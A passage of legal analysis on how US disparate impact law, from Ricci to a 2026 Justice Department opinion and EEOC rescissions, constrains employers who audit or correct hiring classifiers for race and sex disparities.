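Justice Ginsburg's dissent began by noting that in the early 1970s, Black and Hispanic people made up 30% of New Haven's population but 3.6% of its firefighters. She would have allowed the city to act if it had good cause to think the exams would fail a legal challenge. The majority's rule made no allowance for this history. It also did not protect the city from a disparate impact claim. A Black firefighter later sued over the weighting, and in 2011 an appeals court let his case proceed.

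The majority still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Lawyers disagree about how much this permits. In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), Richard Primus describes three ways to read the decision. Under the broadest, any action taken to change a racial outcome is disparate treatment. Under another, courts may order such changes, but employers are restricted in making them on their own. Under the narrowest, New Haven acted unlawfully because its remedy hurt identifiable people who had studied for the exam and passed. On that reading, an employer that revises a classifier before anyone has applied faces much less legal risk.

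Under the strong-basis rule, the better a classifier already in use predicts, the harder it is for an employer to justify overriding its results because of race or sex, even if past injustice explains the whole disparity. The engineering firm's selection ratio is 0.33, but its scores have a correlation of 0.49 with staying two years. That correlation would help the firm defeat a disparate impact claim, so the firm can hardly argue that it had to correct its decisions to avoid losing one.

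### Auditing by group

Comparing selection rates by race or sex does not in itself treat anyone differently. New Haven was held liable for discarding its test results, not for counting who passed. Employers also need such counts to find a faulty label or a feature that works badly for one group. According to DirectEmployers (2026), the White House office that reviews regulations has extended until June 2029 the federal requirement that employers collect and keep data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.

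Scholars disagree about whether an employer may correct a model after seeing its results. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that fairness should be built into a system in advance, because *Ricci* might prevent an employer from correcting it later. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that they had read the case too broadly. Many faults only become visible when people use a model, and she argues that the law lets an employer look for them and change the model for future applicants. *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) gives her some support, since an appeals court allowed Buffalo to replace an old promotion exam as part of a general overhaul.

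Employers have reason to hesitate before auditing a model, because people it rejects can use a finding of disparity as evidence against them. If an employer changes the model soon afterwards, people who would have done better under the old one can use the change as evidence too. An employer is better protected against both claims if it audits the model before launch and records how each change affects accuracy.

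### Changing features and labels before use

Replacing supervisors' ratings with sales figures, or a work record with a practical test, fits most easily within what *Ricci* allows, because the new criterion applies to everyone and nobody already has a result that the change would take away. Kim develops this argument in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), maintaining that a designer can consider race when removing unfairness without treating any applicant worse because of race.

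Methods that use group membership in training, such as Jiang and Nachum's reweighting, are riskier, even if the finished classifier doesn't use it as an input. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that the law permits some uses of race inside an algorithm, such as deciding which other traits are reliable for which people. But a court that followed the broadest reading of *Ricci* would look at the purpose of the weights and could still find disparate treatment.

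It is also harder to say when the design stage ends for a classifier than for an exam. New Haven gave its exam on fixed dates, but a company may retrain a model every month on the previous version's results. If each version counts as a new test, the company can keep improving the model, but if the whole series counts as one test, it loses most of its freedom to do so after the first batch of applicants.

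### Separate cutoffs

Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues implement it, usually needs a different cutoff for each group. Congress appears to have banned this in hiring. In the 1980s, state employment offices ranked job seekers by their percentile on a federal aptitude test among people of the same race, much as Roemer's rule would. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice by forbidding employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

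The best argument for separate cutoffs is that the same score can reflect different levels of ability in different groups. If biased assessors marked down half of group B's qualified applicants, a lower cutoff for B may treat equally qualified people equally. An employer could also argue that a classifier that scores CVs is not a "test". But a rejected applicant from A can point to someone from B who was hired with a lower score, and the statute makes no exception for scores that understate a group's ability. Courts have allowed different standards in some physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, but it relied on physical differences between the sexes. That reasoning does not support a cutoff meant to offset past discrimination.

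Older decisions on affirmative action give employers more support. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) let a company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who had long been shut out of its skilled jobs. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a county promoted a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. No woman had ever held one of its 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court approved both plans because they addressed a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, were temporary, and did not unduly harm other workers. Jason Bent concludes in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that these cases leave room for some fairness constraints that use race. His argument has become harder to make since 2023, and would work best for an employer with a written plan and a record of exclusion in the jobs concerned.

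### What the Supreme Court has said since Ricci

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a group that promoted integrated housing argued that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income homes in Black city neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act, like Title VII, covers disparate impact. But it warned that liability for a statistical gap alone might push defendants towards racial quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. It therefore required plaintiffs to show a robust causal link between a policy and the disparity, and told courts to let defendants explain the valid interests behind their policies.

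Supporters and opponents of disparate impact both cite the decision. Along with its warnings, the Court wrote that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to combat racial isolation, and that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate such an effort. This helps a designer who compares two neutral models and picks the one with less disparate impact.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, and that their programmes used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. It also refused to accept general discrimination in society as a justification, but left a narrow exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

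The exception can apply to one case and not to another that looks the same in the data. If women at the sales company could prove that it had illegally kept the best territories for men, a remedy aimed at that conduct would have a legal basis. Aliyah's employer had nothing to do with her school's budget, so it could not use the exception to favour applicants of her race. The Court did say that a university may consider an applicant's own account of how race affected her life, if the account connects that effect to her character or abilities. An admissions officer can make this individual judgement by reading an applicant's essay, but not by adding points to everyone in a group.

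The decision was about universities, which are subject to the equal protection clause or Title VI, the law on recipients of federal money. It did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*. But Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that Title VI and Title VII use similar language, and opponents of affirmative action in employment have relied on the comparison.

### The argument from pressure

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and rules to the extent that they impose disparate impact liability, and the Attorney General to start repealing such rules under Title VI. The chair of the EEOC later asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact liability under Title VII was constitutional as the agency applied it, and the department's Office of Legal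 Counsel answered on 9 June 2026 that it was not.

Its argument has five steps:

1. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on one protected group or another.
2. Employers who face liability for such effects, and expensive disputes about validation, have an incentive to change their decisions until the numbers balance.
3. An employer that acts for this purpose discriminates by race, even if the means it uses are neutral.
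4. The Constitution forbids the government to push others into discrimination that it could not practise itself.
5. Title VII is therefore constitutional only if disparate impact serves as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the last step of its argument from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* and from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Congress wrote both the Voting Rights Act and Title VII partly in terms of effects, so the comparison has some force. But *Callais* is about drawing electoral districts, and the Court has not applied its reasoning to Title VII.

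The second step is a claim about how employers behave, and the opinion's main example is New Haven. The lenders whom Black and colleagues interviewed had worked under disparate impact rules for years and said they took milder steps, which were removing suspect features, testing for disparities and comparing models. These are the lenders' own accounts, so they don't rule out quiet racial balancing, but they show that employers could respond to such rules without quotas.

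The third step also has a problem, because an employer that drops a useless requirement helps everyone the requirement excluded. In North Carolina in 1960, about two-thirds of white men had no high school diploma, so the ruling against Duke Power's diploma requirement opened jobs to many white workers as well. It is hard to call such a change discrimination against white people, even if concern for Black workers prompted it.

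### Three corrections to Title VII

The first correction concerns business necessity. The Office of Legal Counsel would let an employer keep a practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and it presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and graduation requirements are related to the job. Almost any trained classifier would pass this standard, since even the invented model with a correlation of 0.02 is helpful to some degree.

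This is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress said it wanted to restore the meaning that "business necessity" and "job related" had before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way. A presumption in favour of aptitude tests and diplomas would also have covered the two requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*.

Under the second correction, a plaintiff has to show from the first court filing onwards that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. How much this changes depends on what counts as an outside factor. The engineering firm could say that fewer women have unbroken records because childcare is divided unequally, not because of its classifier. A plaintiff would answer that childcare created the gap in records, but the classifier turned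 it into a gap in hiring. *Griggs* supports the plaintiff, because the company was liable for requiring diplomas even though segregated schools were the reason fewer Black men had them. If courts accepted the firm's argument, disparate impact law would stop covering most of the disparities that come from past discrimination by others.

The Office of Legal Counsel raises a related objection to the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which encouraged employers to consider the effects of discrimination by "other persons or institutions". It argues that the guidelines ignore the need for a causal link to the employer's own practice. Few other official texts encouraged employers to consider such history.

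Finally, plaintiffs must prove that an alternative would have less disparate impact and work equally well once its cost and other burdens are counted. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. For the engineering firm, the expense of writing and marking the practical test could defeat the claim.

The third correction also fits poorly with the argument from pressure. It leaves an employer liable for refusing an equally good method with less disparate impact, so a careful employer has to compare the racial effects of its options. Yet if the employer adopts the method because of those effects, it seems to have discriminated under the opinion's reasoning. An employer could avoid the problem by adopting the method as an ordinary improvement, but a court would have to work out which motive came first.

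The Office of Legal Counsel adds that disparate impact law protects white people and men on the same terms as everyone else. It bases this on *Griggs* and on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Court held that members of a majority do not have to prove more than others in cases of intentional discrimination. A man could therefore bring a disparate impact claim over a model revised to admit more women.

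The opinion also condemns the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that relies on correlations with job performance, the kind a classifier's developers would use. Smaller employers may well find these requirements impossible to meet, which is a good argument for simpler rules but does not show that an employer should need so little evidence.

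### Replies from the critics

According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in response to the opinion that the Justice Department mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII. The first point bears on the argument that disparate impact liability pressures employers to use quotas. An employer with unequal numbers can still win by justifying its practice, so one with a sound test has less need for a quota than the opinion suggests.

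Burrows is more concerned with what would happen without the doctrine. She writes that AI systems can turn away qualified people for reasons that nobody, "including the employer", can adequately explain. Until Congress acts, she writes, civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable. A doctrine limited to likely intent would fit such systems poorly, because a learned model has no motive and the company that bought it may not know which features exclude people.

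The opinion's defenders can reply that Congress should pass a new law to deal with new technology. The law professor Gail Heriot, whose work the Office of Legal Counsel cites repeatedly, argues that current doctrine makes almost every hiring practice presumptively illegal and so gives officials too much choice about whom to pursue. Her complaint has some merit for large employers, because a statistical test will detect even a tiny disparity in their hiring. It is weaker when the disparity is large, as with a selection ratio of 0.33.

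### What binds whom in December 2026

None of this has changed Title VII. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and an opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel guides the executive branch but does not bind courts.

| Source | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, including the 1991 amendments | Private and public employers with at least 15 workers | In force; applicants can sue for disparate impact |
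| *Ricci* and the ban on separate cutoffs | The same employers | In force |
| Executive Order 14281 | Federal agencies | In force |
| Opinion of 9 June 2026 | Federal agencies | In force; judges may reject it |
| Uniform Guidelines | The agencies that adopted them; courts may consult them | Under review for repeal |
| State and city laws | Employers they cover | In force alongside Title VII |

A rejected applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. If the agency declines to pursue it, the applicant can go to court, but without federal investigators who could have demanded the employer's data. The opinion expressly excludes the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so it does not address the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

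The EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines on 6 July 2026, the first of ten planned actions listed by the law firm Ogletree. Employers could previously cite the guidelines as a defence, because Title VII protects anyone who relies in good faith on the agency's written interpretations. Ogletree notes that, for the remaining actions, the agency's agenda is a statement of intent and does not change existing law.

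Colvin reports that the EEOC voted two to one in October to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting. The EEOC said the decision took effect immediately but does not require employers to abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance. A company that stopped using criminal records as a feature can therefore continue to leave them out.

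The Justice Department, like the EEOC, has sent the White House a rule to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and both rules were under review in October. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, citing the June opinion. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a law firm's note, explains that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures and that the effect on private employers is limited.

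Repeal could also make auditing harder. The duty to keep applicants' demographic data comes from the Guidelines' recordkeeping rules, so repealing them may end that duty despite its extension to 2029. Separately, the EEOC has voted to publish a proposal to stop collecting employers' workforce statistics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Employers could still gather such data, but outsiders would have less of it to compare.

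Outside employment, the change goes further. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department did the same in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports that the Labor Department sent the White House a final rule cutting back protections for people in government programmes. Private individuals have not been able to sue under Title VI's disparate impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so once an agency withdraws its rule, nobody can enforce it.

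Some states and cities, by contrast, have adopted rules on the discriminatory effects of automated employment decisions. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, apply disparate impact to these systems and treat an employer's testing for bias as relevant evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. New York City requires an annual bias audit of many automated hiring tools, with selection rates published by race and sex. The 2025 order directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, but Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require something that Title VII forbids.

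A case now before the Supreme Court could affect both sides of the dispute. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes how Montgomery County, Maryland, fills places at four selective schools. Pupils who score well enough on a standardised test enter a lottery, and those at more affluent schools need higher scores. Parents say the county designed this race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American ones. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not under-represented among those admitted relative to their share of applicants.

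The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that such a policy is intentional discrimination. The ruling could also affect employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. If the parents win, a company that chose a neutral feature to hire more Black applicants might face a claim from another group, even if that group still did well under the new model. Such claims would make it legally riskier to redesign a classifier before use, which seemed to be the safest form of correction after *Ricci*.

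### Who should bear the cost

These disputes raise the question of who should pay when accurate predictions reflect an unjust past. Suppose the engineering firm needed 500 people and could predict perfectly who would stay for two years. It could hire the 300 men and 200 women who would stay. If it hired 250 of each instead, 50 of the women would leave within two years. If replacing each engineer cost $40,000, an invented figure, the firm would pay $2 million because of an unequal division of childcare that it may have done nothing to cause. A competitor that hired the 300 men and 200 women would avoid that cost.

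The alternative also burdens the women the firm turns away. Under Title VII, who bears the burden depends on whether the employer can justify the disparity. If the practical test works as well as the work record, the law as Congress wrote it can make the firm switch to the test, and 60 more women get through. The opinion of June 2026 would shift more of the burden to applicants by accepting weaker justifications, but it would keep this basic rule.

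Barocas and Selbst describe Title VII's standard as one of defensible disparate impact. An employer has to remove the disparities it cannot justify and may keep the rest, even when earlier discrimination helped produce them. They think past injustice can be a good reason for society to act, but on their reading Title VII does not require any one employer to remedy all of it.
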